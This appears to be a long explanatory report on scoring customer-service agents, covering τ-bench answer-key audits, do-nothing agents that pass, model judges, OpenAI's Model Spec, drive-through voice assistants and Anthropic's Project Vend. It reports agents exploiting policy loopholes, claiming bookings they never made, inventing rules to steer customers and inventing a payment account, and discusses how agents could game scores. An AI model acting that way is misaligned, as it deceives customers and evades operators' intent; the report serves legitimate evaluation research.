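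Anthropic also tested a policy which specified that the aim was to prevent both direct and indirect routes to a modification, and Opus 4.5 stopped using the loopholes. This suggests that the model had assumed that whatever the policy didn't prohibit was allowed, rather than setting out to help the customer regardless of what the airline wanted. Anthropic gives no figures for this test, including the number of conversations. A company also has to know about a loophole before it can close it, and Opus 4.5 found two that the policy's writers had apparently missed.

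The auditors also disagree about this case. Anthropic describes the result of the upgrade as something "the policy was designed to prevent". Cuadron and colleagues treat upgrading first as compliant, and one of their corrected keys includes it. According to Cao, τ³-bench permits the upgrade in one task and refuses it in another, although the same clause applies to both. Sierra settled each task separately by changing the customer's instructions and left the policy unchanged. An agent can now pass both tasks, but anyone writing a new task about basic economy would still have to guess whether the policy allows the upgrade.

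*SENTINEL* (2026), which generates customer-service tasks for training agents, has a review rule that an answer key calling for refusal is valid only if there is no compliant way to grant the request. Under this rule, a reviewer would have to reject the basic economy tasks or close the gap in the policy before accepting them. The rule also covers the earlier case of the customer who had booked within the last 24 hours and could cancel and rebook.

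### Comparison with computer-use benchmarks

Wrong verdicts are also common outside dialogue. In July 2026, Dong, Ma and colleagues audited 150 recorded failures by agents operating websites and desktop programs in five benchmarks (*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, 2026). Two language models reviewed every attempt, including the screenshots. Two groups of people then independently reviewed 104 of them, including all those on which the models disagreed.

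| Judgement | Attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent really failed | 122 | 81.3% |
| The agent reached a valid outcome that the test rejected | 16 | 10.7% |
| The task was broken | 7 | 4.7% |
| The records were not enough to decide | 5 | 3.3% |

The valid outcomes and broken tasks together account for 23 wrong verdicts, or 15.3% (95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%). One agent correctly listed five book recommendations but failed because of how the test matched the text. Another task involved the computer's battery level, but the virtual machine had no battery. An agent that reported this would have been right, much as a booking agent is right to explain that it has no tool for taxis.

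The rate of wrong verdicts varied between benchmarks. Dong and colleagues found none among 24 failures on WorkArena, which checks specific records in business software, and 5 among 23 on WebArena, where strict answer matching caused the errors. These samples are too small for precise comparisons. The rate also varied between reviewers. On the 104 attempts that all of them reviewed, individual reviewers considered between 7.7% and 20.2% of the verdicts wrong.

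If 15.3% of an agent's failures are benchmark errors, correcting them changes its overall score by much less than 15 points. For example, if an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks, about 4 of its 40 failures would be valid outcomes and about 2 would be broken tasks. Counting the 4 as passes and excluding the 2 gives 64 out of 98, or about 65%. Errors affected the airline tasks much more. GPT-5's failure rate on them fell from 54.7% to 21.1% in the corrected version, although more detailed instructions explain part of the drop.

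Dong and colleagues checked only failures, so their audit doesn't show how many passes were wrong. If 4 of the agent's 60 passes were also undeserved, they would roughly offset the undeserved failures, and the agent's original score would be about right.

### How an agent can pass by doing nothing

τ-bench does have undeserved passes. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, developed a checklist for tests of agents and applied it to ten benchmarks. For τ-bench, they considered an agent that returns an empty response to everything. It scored 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the shop tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o had scored about 35% on the airline tasks.

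The passes come from tasks in which the agent should refuse a request, such as a customer's request to cancel a non-refundable ticket and get a refund.

1. The test starts with a database in which the ticket is booked.
2. A good agent looks up the ticket, finds that it is non-refundable, and explains to the customer why it can't give a refund. Looking up a ticket doesn't change the database.
3. The do-nothing agent looks up nothing and sends an empty reply. The database doesn't change this time either.
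4. The test compares the final database with the annotated one, in which the ticket is still booked. Both agents match, so each gets 1 for its actions.
5. The test then checks whether the agent's messages contain the required information. This task requires none, so each agent gets 1 for its messages as well.
6. The final score is 1 × 1 = 1 for both.

An agent that told the customer "I've cancelled your ticket and refunded you" without calling any tool would pass too. The customer might then miss a flight that was still booked. Comparing databases exposes a false claim of success only when the request should have gone through, so in a task like this one it can't distinguish a false claim from an honest refusal.

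Repeating the task doesn't expose the do-nothing agent, which behaves identically every time and so has a pass^k of 38% for any value of *k*. By that measure it would look exceptionally reliable. Four of the 13 agents on Princeton's page scored below 38% on the original airline tasks.

Zhu and colleagues also considered an agent that replies with the entire database, including other customers' details. It scored slightly higher, 40% on airline tasks and 9.6% on shop tasks, because a few more tasks require only that the reply include a particular piece of text, which appears somewhere in the database.

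A capable agent that passes these 19 tasks, which make up 38 points of the airline score, may have read the policy and refused properly, but the score doesn't show whether it did. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) investigates a similar problem, "corrupt success", by having a language model read whole τ-bench conversations together with the policy and the answer key.

Correcting answer keys doesn't stop a do-nothing agent from earning credit, and can let it pass more tasks. In the corrections by Cuadron and colleagues, four airline tasks that previously required no change to the database now require one, so the do-nothing agent should fail them. But four others that previously required a change now require none, including the two in which the agent should no longer award a certificate. The do-nothing agent would probably still score about 38% on the corrected tasks under the same scoring method.

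The audits also missed some of each other's findings. Zhu and colleagues passed τ-bench on the correctness of its answer keys because the original paper described manual checks. Cuadron and colleagues found the errors by going through the keys themselves, but they concentrated on responses that the keys wrongly rejected. Finding responses that the keys wrongly accepted requires examining the passes as well.

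### What changes when the goal is implausible

These audits covered ordinary requests, such as returning a bottle or moving a flight by a day. No comparable audit exists for absurd goals, so the figure of 24 faulty tasks in 50 can't be applied to them. Some of the same problems should occur with absurd goals, and a few are probably worse.

The do-nothing problem grows with the share of requests an agent should refuse. If every request in a test is infeasible and the right outcome is an unchanged database, an agent that does nothing scores 100%. This matters for repairing the test by Chalamalasetti and colleagues, in which the answer key required booking "a table for −2". Changing the key to "no booking" would correctly pass an agent that declined, but it would also wrongly pass one that ignored the user or invented a reference number.

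The new key would still reject an agent that suggested a table for 2 and booked it after the user agreed. As long as the goal doesn't specify whether −2 was a typing error, the task is underspecified, like the one with two credit cards.

Gaps in policies probably matter more for unusual goals. Cao confirmed only 5 of the 17 loopholes in the conversations and found the other 12 by reading the rules. Current tasks mostly involve common situations, so they may rarely touch those 12. A lone traveller who orders eight train tickets is more likely to run into a gap in a rule written with families in mind. Cao also expects more varied tasks to expose more gaps. The shop results suggest one limit, since strict software can prevent an ambiguous rule from having any effect. A schema that accepts only 1 to 8 people stops the agent from booking for −2, but it doesn't determine what the agent should tell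 the user.

Annotators can enter the wrong passenger's name in any task, so there is no reason to expect more clerical errors in absurd tasks than in ordinary ones. But when a program generates the goals, as in the absurd-booking test, one error, such as a hotel type that the schema forbids, can affect many tasks. Running the answer key through the same software may not reveal the error. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), an audit of tests based on written policies, identifies some mistakes that were present both when the reference answers were generated and when they were replayed.

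Dropping faulty tasks, as Princeton did, is a reasonable way to compare agents on ordinary service requests, but it is less suitable for studying odd ones. Tasks tend to be disputed when the policy is unclear, and these tasks also require an agent to decide whether to refuse, ask or look for an alternative. An agent's score on the 26 remaining tasks therefore gives less information about how it would handle a request nobody had planned for.

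## Scoring methods and developers' rules that define a correct response

An answer key covers only the requests its writers thought of. Developers also publish general rules for how their models should behave, and these apply to any request, including a request to book a table for minus 2 people. For example, OpenAI's Model Spec covers the models in ChatGPT and the company's other products.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

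The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) ranks instructions by who gives them. OpenAI's rules come first, then those of the developer who builds an application, then the user's. An airline that builds a booking agent counts as the developer, so its policy outranks a customer's wishes.

| Rule | Applied to a booking |
|---|---|
| An instruction does not apply if the model suspects it is mistaken | The agent should not try to book for −2 |
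| If the model can't fulfil an instruction, it should be open about this and follow the rest, or refuse if it can't proceed | An agent with no tool for taxis tells the user so and still books the hotel |
| A later instruction replaces an earlier one at the same level | "Yes, 2" replaces "minus 2" |
| An instruction does not apply if it conflicts with the wording or implied intent of a higher one | A customer can't override the purpose of the airline's policy |

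The request for minus 2 is probably a mistake and is also impossible to fulfil, and these rules treat the two problems differently. The model should typically ignore an instruction that doesn't apply, but say so when it can't fulfil one. An agent that followed only the rule about mistakes might drop the minus sign without telling the user.

The current version, dated 29 October 2026, comes closer to settling this. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models now take more consequential actions, so they need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. In the central passage, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI argues that a model that only follows instructions literally will fail in cases nobody fully anticipated, but one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines the user's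 agency. Sending −2 to the booking system would be too literal, and booking for 2 without telling the user would be deciding privately, which leaves proposing 2 or asking how many people are coming.

The model may also raise something the user has overlooked, as long as it doesn't treat its prediction of the user's decision as the decision. An agent could tell a lone traveller that eight tickets is a lot, but would have to book eight if he still wanted them.

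According to Mowshowitz, the model should check with users who might not endorse their request on reflection, and ask for clarification where necessary. It should cover all readings of an ambiguous request if possible. That works for a written answer, but an agent booking a restaurant can't sensibly reserve one table for 2 people and another for 12.

The new version also covers memories and earlier conversations, which the model should use without overriding the details of a request. A customer's past bookings for 2 would make 2 a better guess for "−2", but wouldn't justify changing a clear request for 8. Under another rule, the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the task seems to be a simulation, unless someone has explicitly told it otherwise. This matters here because a request for minus 2 people looks much like a test.

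Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists honesty, including truthfulness about what the model does, among the five values. A model that invents a booking reference would break that rule.

The Spec is harder to apply to the basic economy tickets that Claude Opus 4.5 found ways to change. Claude isn't an OpenAI model, but under the Spec a GPT model in the same position should not get around a restriction indirectly, and should put the implied intent of the airline's policy ahead of a customer's request. However, the auditors disagreed about what that intent was, and it can't be determined from a general rule.

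Anthropic has written a constitution for its Claude models. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's principles and rules of action. Rules of action are easier to turn into tests, because a tester can check in a single conversation whether an agent admitted that it couldn't do something, but needs many conversations to observe a character trait.

These documents don't show how models actually behave. OpenAI stated in 2025 that its production models did not yet fully reflect the Spec, and according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the current version contains the same admission. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI released the prompts it had used to evaluate models against an earlier version, so outsiders can run some of the tests themselves.

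Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little help with difficult cases. The same problem limits the Spec's use as an answer key. It clearly rules out silently correcting −2, but it doesn't settle whether an agent should question an order for eight tickets.

### Accepting different routes to the same booking

Older tests often compare each reply with the corresponding one in a recorded conversation, so an agent can lose marks for asking a sensible question at a different point. In *Building Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems via Instruction Guidance without Annotated Data*, Gao and Choi (2026) instead let the agent hold a whole conversation with a simulated user. This user withholds details until the agent explicitly asks for them, and reminds the agent to correct its mistakes.

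After the conversation, a separate module extracts its slots and values and compares them with those in a reference dialogue. Precision is the share of the agent's slots that also occur in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's slots that occur in the agent's conversation. Further scores count only slots with the right value.

The score no longer depends on the order of the questions, but it still depends on the values. Suppose the reference is a table at an Italian restaurant in the centre, on Friday at 7 pm, for −2 people. An agent that asks about the number and then books for 2 has all five slots and four correct values, so it scores 100% on slots and 80% on values. This is more lenient than a score of zero, but an agent that changed −2 to 2 without asking would get the same 80%.

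The scores can also penalize harmless additions to a response. Asking whether a hotel guest needs parking is often good service, but it may lower precision if the reference dialogue never mentions parking.

Gao and Choi tested systems on ordinary MultiWOZ goals. Google's Gemma 4 supplied 76.4% of the requested details found in the reference dialogues, compared with 36.7% for GALAXY, the 2022 system that invented an answer about pets. GALAXY had higher slot precision (88.4% against 77.3%). When the models also received step-by-step instructions extracted from past dialogues, Qwen3's share of requested details fell from 72.2% to 48.2%, while Gemma 4's hardly changed. Gao and Choi still consider such instructions necessary to enforce a company's policies.

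### Checking how the agent got there

An agent can also make the right booking in the wrong way. In *Beyond Task Completion*, researchers at the travel-technology company Amadeus had three models attempt each of τ-bench's shop and airline tasks four times. GPT-5 then ran six checks on every transcript.

| Check | What it covers | A failure from the airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | The agent's actions follow the rules | Mistral changed a destination from LaGuardia to JFK, which the policy forbids |
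| Policy faithfulness | The agent describes the rules correctly | Kimi told a customer about a 48-hour free cancellation period that does not exist |
| Execution consistency | The agent does what it claims to do | A customer agreed to a transfer, but GPT-5 never made it |
| Data faithfulness | Facts match the tool results | Mistral quoted a total of $282 when the prices added up to $542 |
| Intent adherence | The agent respects what the customer has stated | A customer agreed to pay $69, and Mistral charged $209 |
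| Question fulfilment | The agent answers each question or explains why not | GPT-5 transferred a customer without answering a question first |

The stricter score multiplies τ-bench's usual score by the results of the checks:

$$U' = U \times I_1 \times I_2 \times I_3 \times I_4 \times I_5 \times I_6$$

Here $U$ is 1 if the conversation passes the ordinary test, and each $I$ is 1 if the agent passes that check. A conversation that passes the ordinary test therefore still counts as a failure if the agent fails any check.

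| Agent's model | Shop, usual score | Shop, with checks | Airline, usual score | Airline, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes failed at least one check. On the shop tasks, Mistral did better than Kimi by the usual score but worse with the checks, so a company's choice of agent could depend on the scoring method. Even GPT-5 had only a 24% chance of completing a shop task cleanly on all four attempts, and an 18% chance for an airline task.

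One of Kimi's successes included something close to a silent correction. A customer changing flights wanted the refund on a certificate. The booking system rejected the certificate, so Kimi switched to a gift card without asking. The answer key happened to specify the gift card, so the conversation passed, even though Kimi had also told the customer that an 11 pm flight left at 5 pm.

All six checks count equally, so leaving a question unanswered lowers an agent's score as much as inventing a price. The researchers suggest weighting violations by how much harm they could do.

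### The phantom booking

One conversation in *Beyond Task Completion* passed only because it ended too soon. A customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel a basic economy flight, and GPT-5 correctly refused. As the policy required, it also refused to move the flight to 22 May or add insurance. It then offered her a new booking for that date. She chose the flights, agreed to pay $186, and wrote "Yes, please go ahead and book it."

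GPT-5 never made the booking because the simulated customer put the end-of-conversation marker in the same message as her "yes", leaving the agent no turn in which to act. A real customer would have believed she had a seat.

τ-bench counted this as a success because the answer key expected the agent to refuse everything and leave the database unchanged, and the database had not changed. If the conversation had continued for one more turn, GPT-5 would have booked the flights and scored zero, although the policy allows agents to make new bookings. The researchers found another conversation that ended the same way, after a grieving widower confirmed a $771 booking but before the agent could make it.

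The task also had written conditions that the agent should not cancel the original reservation or change its flight. A new booking meets both conditions, but the comparison of whole databases overrides them. A key that checked only the original reservation would pass the conversation with or without the new booking. But it would also pass an agent that booked a flight nobody had asked for, so the key should accept a new booking only if the customer has explicitly agreed to it.

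The researchers call this arguably the best customer service in their collection. Yet it would have failed their all-or-nothing checks even if the booking had gone through, because the customer had ruled out a transfer to a human "under no circumstances" and GPT-5 tried to transfer her anyway.

### When a refusal counts

In the phantom booking and many other τ-bench tasks, the agent should refuse, but the test doesn't check what it tells the customer. *OmniSmartHome* (Jung, Yoo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that control household devices in response to spoken requests, does check what the agent says. A quarter of its 1,360 synthetic requests are impossible, as are half of the 272 requests that people acted out in real rooms. In one impossible request, the son wants less humidity in his room, which has no device that can reduce it. The agent should explain this and leave the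 devices in other rooms alone.

For most feasible requests, a program checks the final state of the devices. For impossible ones, a model judge receives the true reason the request is impossible, the record of tool calls and the agent's answer. The answer must meet four conditions, listed below with invented examples for a user who wants to speed up a fan that is already at full speed.

| Condition | An answer that fails |
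|---|---|
| It clearly refuses | "Done, though you may not notice much difference" |
| It gives the right reason | "I can't, because there is no fan in this room" |
| It claims no action towards the request | "It can't go faster, but I've scheduled an increase for later" |
| Its facts agree with the tool record | "I can't, because it's already at its maximum of 80%", when the record has 100% |

The judge doesn't deduct points for extra suggestions or clarifying questions. The same conditions would work well for a request to book a table for −2 people. An agent could pass by replying, "I can't book for −2 because the system takes parties of 1 to 8. Did you mean 2?" An agent that did nothing would fail because it didn't refuse, and one that invented a reference number would fail because it claimed to have acted.

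The conditions work less well for an agent that only asks a question. Some of the impossible requests give two times that don't match, such as "in 25 minutes, at 11:43". "Which time did you mean?" is a good reply, but a strict judge could fail it because it doesn't clearly state that the agent can't carry out the request. Jung and colleagues also score only the response to a single request. If the user replies "Yes, 2" and the agent books the table, there is no longer a refusal to judge.

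### One dialogue scored in five ways

A user might ask for a table for minus 2. In a confirmed correction, the agent asks "Did you mean 2?", the user replies "Yes, 2", and the agent books for 2 and tells the user so. In a silent correction, the agent books for 2 without asking and replies only "Your table is booked".

| Scoring method | Confirmed correction | Silent correction |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the original goal of −2 | Fail | Fail |
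| Match with the goal the user last confirmed | Pass | Fail |
| Database state, with a booking for 2 as the key | Pass | Pass |
| Rubric on conduct | Pass | Fail |
| The user's own judgement | Probably pass | Probably pass |

Both agents fail when scored on whether they match the original goal, as in the absurd-booking test. They pass the database comparison, but only because someone has already decided that 2 is the right number.

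If the test compares the booking with the goal the user last confirmed, the result depends on what counts as confirmation. In the silent version, the user has asked for −2 and agreed to nothing else, so the booking doesn't match. But if the test counted a closing "Thanks!" as agreement, the silent correction would pass too. The test should count only an explicit answer that the user gives before the agent makes the booking.

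The rubric could cover whether the agent raised the odd number, got the user's agreement before booking and described the booking truthfully. RPCBench's rubric similarly gives no points for changing a condition without telling the user. Partial credit seems fair for an agent that books first but adds "for 2 people", at least if cancelling is easy, because the user can still object.

Users can't easily tell the two agents apart. Someone who typed a stray dash gets the right table from either agent, and the message "Your table is booked" doesn't show that the agent guessed. A user who had meant 12 would only find out at the restaurant, long after rating the conversation.

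A test can also combine these methods. For example, it can require the booking in the database to match the number the user last confirmed. To pass, an agent has to ask the user about −2 and then make the booking. An agent that silently corrects the number or only pretends to make the booking fails.

### Strict keys and model judges

A program that compares two databases always gives the same result for the same records and costs almost nothing to run. The agent's messages can't affect that result, but a model judge reads them and might accept a confident but false explanation.

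GPT-5 made this kind of mistake as an agent in *Beyond Task Completion*. A customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked her up and found a regular membership, but still described her as a Gold member when it transferred her to a human. The conversation passed under the strict key because GPT-5 had looked up the customer and changed nothing in the database. When GPT-5 later judged the conversation, it identified the contradiction. A judge with a specific question to answer may be harder to mislead than an agent dealing with an insistent customer, though a single case is weak evidence.

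The main argument for flexible judging is that many serious failures, such as the false Gold membership or the wrong departure time, don't show up in the database. Scoring against a strict answer key also repeats any errors its writer made. *TD-EVAL* (Acikgoz, Guo and colleagues, 2025) scores each reply for how well it fits the conversation, the database and the policy, then compares whole dialogues in pairs. On MultiWOZ and τ-bench, this method agreed with human judgements better than traditional scores and other LLM-based scores did.

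To check their judge, the Amadeus researchers reviewed a random sample of 150 of its assessments and confirmed 134 (89.3%). They also read all 131 successful airline conversations in which the judge had reported a violation, and agreed that 124 (94.7%) contained one. In some of the other seven, the judge had counted something the simulator did as a violation by the agent.

The review of the 131 conversations measures how often a reported violation was real, but not how many violations the judge missed. On the airline tasks, GPT-5 had about 120 successes. The judge reported violations in 32 of them, and 2 of those were false alarms. If it missed violations in more than 2 of the other 88, the true share of flawed successes is higher than the reported 27%. GPT-5 was also the judge here, so any leniency towards its own conversations would have led to missed violations, which this review couldn't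 reveal.

To check for actions the agent shouldn't have taken, the researchers also automatically compared its actions with those in the answer key. The comparison confirmed 155 of the 171 violations the judge had reported. But mistakes in the key can make the comparison wrong too. If the phantom booking had gone through, the comparison would have counted the new flight as an unauthorised action.

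Model judges seem to do better with narrow questions. In RPCBench, people agreed with the judges far more often about whether an answer mentioned an error than about how well it handled the error. A rubric for the minus 2 case should therefore have judges check whether the agent mentioned the number before booking, rather than whether it was helpful.

Some scoring questions are narrow enough for a program to answer. In the absurd-booking test, the agent already had to use a "followup" call to ask the user questions. If that call had fields for the slot and the proposed value, and the simulated user returned a yes or no with its message, a program could check for consent without a model judge. The conversation would be less natural, but a strict key could then distinguish corrections the user confirmed from those the agent made silently.

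### Agents that talk users out of what they want

An agent scored against the goal the user last confirmed can succeed by persuading the user to want something else. Suppose 100 people travelling alone each want eight train tickets. The agent suggests one ticket to each of them, 30 give in, and the other 70 insist on eight and get them. The agent scores 100% because every booking matches what the user last confirmed, even though 30 people got one ticket instead of the eight they wanted.

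Something similar has already happened in a test, in which GPT-5.4 invented a rule that led a shop customer to give up on exchanging a laptop. That conversation would probably count as a success if it were scored against the last confirmed goal.

Training on such a score would be worse than testing with it, because an agent could earn rewards by steering every user towards whatever is easiest to book. It might learn this quickly from simulated users, since they are easier to steer than people.

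The method is still reasonable because people change their minds when they learn that a restaurant is full or that they have made a mistake. OpenAI's rules also let a later instruction replace an earlier one. A score that always used the original goal would penalize an agent for telling users something they needed to know.

| Safeguard | Table for −2, changed to 2 | Eight tickets, changed to one |
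|---|---|---|
| The written goal specifies whether the value is a slip and what else the user would accept | Allowed if −2 is a slip | Not allowed |
| A change counts only if a real obstacle prevented the original request | Allowed, because the schema rejects −2 | Not allowed, because the agent could have booked eight |
| Everything the agent told the user about the obstacle must be true | Allowed | Fails if the agent claimed that one was the limit |

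Labelling the goal is the most reliable safeguard in a simulation, because whoever writes the goal can decide what the user really wants. With labelled goals, evaluators can also measure persuasion by reporting two scores. Among the 100 travellers, all of whom meant eight, the agent scores 100% against the last confirmed goal and 70% against the original one. The 30-point gap is the share of users the agent persuaded to change their goal. For goals labelled as slips, a large gap would be a good sign.

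A company running a live service has no written user goals to consult, so it would have to rely on the other two safeguards. A program can check whether an obstacle is real by trying the original request against the schema and the database. This check doesn't detect a poor substitute. For example, an agent may truthfully say that it has no dungeons, then offer only the most expensive hotel in town. A company could also look at what customers do after the conversation. If many of those who accepted one ticket return within the hour to buy seven more, the agent is probably talking people out of what they want.

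## Reports from deployed assistants

Live services usually have no record of the correct response to each request, so most evidence about how they handle odd requests comes from customers' videos, news stories and companies' own accounts. Customers post funny failures and journalists cover serious ones, but hardly anyone films an assistant politely explaining that it can't do something. These reports therefore can't show how often assistants mishandle odd requests, even when a company publishes its total number of orders. They do show what real customers ask for, and sometimes why.

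### 18,000 cups of water

In the best-known case, from 2025, a customer at a Taco Bell drive-through in the United States asked the chain's voice assistant for 18,000 cups of water, which would take ten hours to fill at one cup every two seconds.

Reports differ on what happened after a man ordered 18,000 waters from Taco Bell's AI drive-through. According to the BBC's *Taco Bell rethinks AI drive-through after man orders 18,000 waters*, the order "seemingly crashed the system". IBTimes UK's *Taco Bell is Using AI to Take Your Order at Drive-thru's* describes a clip titled "How to Bypass AI", in which the assistant passes the customer to an employee almost at once, as he intended. In Cybernews' *Taco Bell AI drive-thru rollout stalls after trolls order 18,000 water cups* (2025), the speaker sputters out before a worker asks for his order.

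A deliberate handover seems more likely than a crash. Scoop Upworthy's *Man shares simple 3-word hack to skip Taco Bell’s AI* describes a similar clip in which a customer says "One thousand waters" and the assistant offers to fetch a team member.

If the assistant handed the customer over to an employee by design, it responded well. Unlike a request for a table for −2, an order for 18,000 waters is probably not a mistake. The customer is joking or wants to talk to a person, and an employee can deal with either. Asking "Did you mean 18?" would only have annoyed him.

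Many customers have a reason to place an absurd order to reach an employee. In a YouGov survey cited by Scoop Upworthy, 55% of Americans preferred to order from a person at the drive-through and 4% preferred a chatbot. A company that counted absurd orders in its logs would therefore include people who wanted a human. It could separate them from other customers who place absurd orders by letting customers ask for an employee directly.

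Dane Mathews, Taco Bell's chief digital and technology officer, told The Wall Street Journal at the time that the company would respond by coaching restaurants on when to use the assistant and when employees should monitor it or step in. He thought people might handle orders better than the assistant at busy times.

Restaurant Dive reports that Taco Bell's parent company, Yum, slowed its rollout of voice ordering in August 2025 after complaints and prank orders, but by July 2026 Taco Bell had voice ordering from the supplier Omilia in more than 890 restaurants. The expansion isn't good evidence that anyone had fixed the handling of absurd orders, because Restaurant Dive appears to link the pranks to a different system, built with Nvidia. Fox Business' *Taco Bell ramps up voice AI use across nearly 900 drive-thrus* (2026) reports that Taco Bell claims higher staff retention and orders that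 take no longer than before, but neither measures how the assistant handles strange requests.

### Ordinary orders that came out strange

In another Taco Bell clip, with over 21.5 million views, a man orders a large Mountain Dew and the assistant keeps asking what he would like to drink with it. His order was normal, as were most of the orders that went wrong in a trial at McDonald's.

McDonald's began testing a voice assistant with IBM in 2021 and announced the end of the trial in June 2024. It had installed the system at 100 American restaurants, according to CBS News' *McDonald's ends AI drive-thru orders*. One customer wanted a hash brown, a sweet tea and a Coke, but the assistant added nine sweet teas, and she gave up on the order. Another asked for water and vanilla ice cream and found two portions of butter and four packets of ketchup on her bill. ABC News' *McDonald's is ending its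 test run of AI-powered drive-thrus with IBM* describes a video in which the assistant keeps adding orders of chicken nuggets while the customers laugh and ask it to stop. The assistant also sometimes picked up orders from other cars.

McDonald's did not comment on these incidents or on the system's accuracy. Unnamed sources told CNBC that the technology had trouble with accents and dialects.

These requests were ordinary, but the assistant recorded them as odd ones. In a voice order, the system can make mistakes as well as the customer, because it may misrecognize an accent or pick up engine noise or sound from the car behind. An improbable order is therefore more likely to be a mistake, which strengthens the case for checking it with the customer.

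Reading the whole order back takes a few seconds and would cover both the nine sweet teas and the butter with ice cream, provided the assistant acts on the reply. A limit on quantities would not have helped with the teas, since nine is a reasonable number for a group, and the software should not ban butter with ice cream, because somebody may want it. The customers with the nuggets objected repeatedly, without effect. A limit on the total would at least have stopped the assistant sooner, since one customer's nuggets came to hundreds of dollars, according to the BBC.

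McDonald's now plans to try again with a new assistant, Archy. It is due to reach American restaurants from 2027 as part of a system that also weighs bags before they leave the window, according to PYMNTS's *McDonald's Puts AI in Charge of the Drive-Thru* (2026). Weighing can catch packing mistakes, but if the assistant records nine teas instead of one, a bag with nine teas will have the expected weight. McDonald's puts Archy's accuracy above 90%, which would still allow a mistake in nearly one order in ten if the figure refers to whole orders.

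### How often staff step in

Several companies and trade publications have released figures on how often employees take over from a voice assistant. The most detailed come from the research company Intouch Insight, which sent mystery shoppers to three chains in 2025. The shoppers confirmed that voice AI was in use on 120 visits, and staff intervened in 22% of those. The Next Web's *Taco Bell's voice AI expansion* reports these results but strongly favours Hi Auto, the supplier with the lowest intervention rate.

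QSR Magazine's mystery shoppers found that AI completed 40% of orders without an employee at three chains, double the previous year's share, according to PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally’s AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (2026). A news release quoted in QSR Web's *Bojangles extends AI drive-thru partnership as Bo-Linda tops 1M weekly orders* (2026) gives a 98% success rate for Bojangles, a chicken chain that uses Hi Auto's system.

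| Chain | Source of the figure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bojangles | Intouch Insight, 2025 | Staff intervened in 3% of visits |
| Taco Bell | Intouch Insight, 2025 | Staff intervened in 30% of visits |
| Wendy's | Intouch Insight, 2025 | Staff intervened in 33% of visits |
| Burger King, Taco Bell and Wendy's | QSR Magazine, 2026 | Staff intervened in 60% of orders |
| Bojangles | News release, 2026 | 98% of orders succeeded |

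QSR Magazine's figures imply that staff intervened in about 80% of orders in the previous year, far more than Intouch Insight found at two of the same chains in 2025. The two sets of mystery shoppers can't have been counting the same thing. One set may have counted brief help from an employee and the other only full takeovers.

The 3% intervention rate for Bojangles is also less certain than it looks. The three chains' rates average exactly 22%, which suggests about 40 visits to each, so the 3% probably comes from a single intervention. With so few visits, the true rate could be as high as 13%, though it is still almost certainly lower than Taco Bell's. Bojangles takes more than a million orders a week, so a 98% success rate would leave about 20,000 unsuccessful orders.

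None of these figures separates unusual requests from other reasons for a handover, such as a noisy engine or a customer who wants to speak to a person. A lower rate also isn't always better. At Checkers & Rally's, a burger chain whose assistant takes 1.1 million orders a month, the number that needed an employee fell by half between January and December 2026. The assistant may now understand more orders, but the number would also fall if it accepted orders it should hand over, such as one for 18,000 cups of water. Companies would need to report wrong orders alongside handovers to show which has happened.

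### The tungsten cubes

Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, is the fullest account of an agent dealing with odd customers. For about a month, Anthropic and the safety company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, email suppliers, keep notes, change prices and chat with customers on Slack. Andon Labs did the physical work and secretly acted as the wholesaler.

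Claudius had instructions to make a profit and permission to sell more than the usual snacks. An employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal. Other employees then wanted cubes too, and Claudius began selling what it called "specialty metal items".

Tungsten cubes are an odd thing to buy from an office fridge, but Claudius was right to accept the orders because the customers meant them and it could get the cubes. Steering the customers towards crisps would have been over-correcting. Claudius's mistake was to quote prices without first finding out what the cubes would cost. It gave one cube away, and its largest fall in net worth came from buying many cubes to sell for less than it had paid.

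The same agent also passed up a profitable request. A customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that was available online for $15. Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind, and missed a profit of up to $85. The requests for the cubes and the Irn-Bru were both unusual but possible to fill, and a quick price search would have pointed to the right decision in each case. Claudius could search for products when it tried, and quickly found two suppliers of Dutch products when someone asked for the Dutch chocolate milk Chocomel.

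Customers also talked Claudius into many discounts. One pointed out that a 25% discount for Anthropic employees made little sense when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests immediately.

For a while Claudius also asked customers to send payments to an account it had made up. On 1 April it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. This was an empty commitment of the kind that Tang and colleagues found in responses to requests for reminders, although Claudius had also become confused about whether it was human.

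### What the later versions changed

A second report, Anthropic's *Project Vend*, followed in December 2025. Claude Sonnet 4, and later Sonnet 4.5, ran the shop with several new tools and procedures.

| Problem in the first phase | Change |
|---|---|
| Selling below cost | Claudius could always see what it had paid for each item in stock |
| Quoting prices and delivery times without research | Its instructions required it to check both before replying |
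| Ordering goods before the customer had paid | It could send a payment link and collect the money first |
| Losing track of customers and orders | It had software for recording them |

The checks led to higher prices and longer delivery times, which were also more realistic. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. The shop even made money on some tungsten cubes, partly because Andon Labs bought a laser engraving machine and no longer had to pay others to engrave them.

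Anthropic considers the compulsory checks among the most effective changes. This is plausible, since they directly address the mistake behind the cubes. But the models had also improved, and employees had begun to tire of asking for discounts. No shop used the new model with the old procedures, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed.
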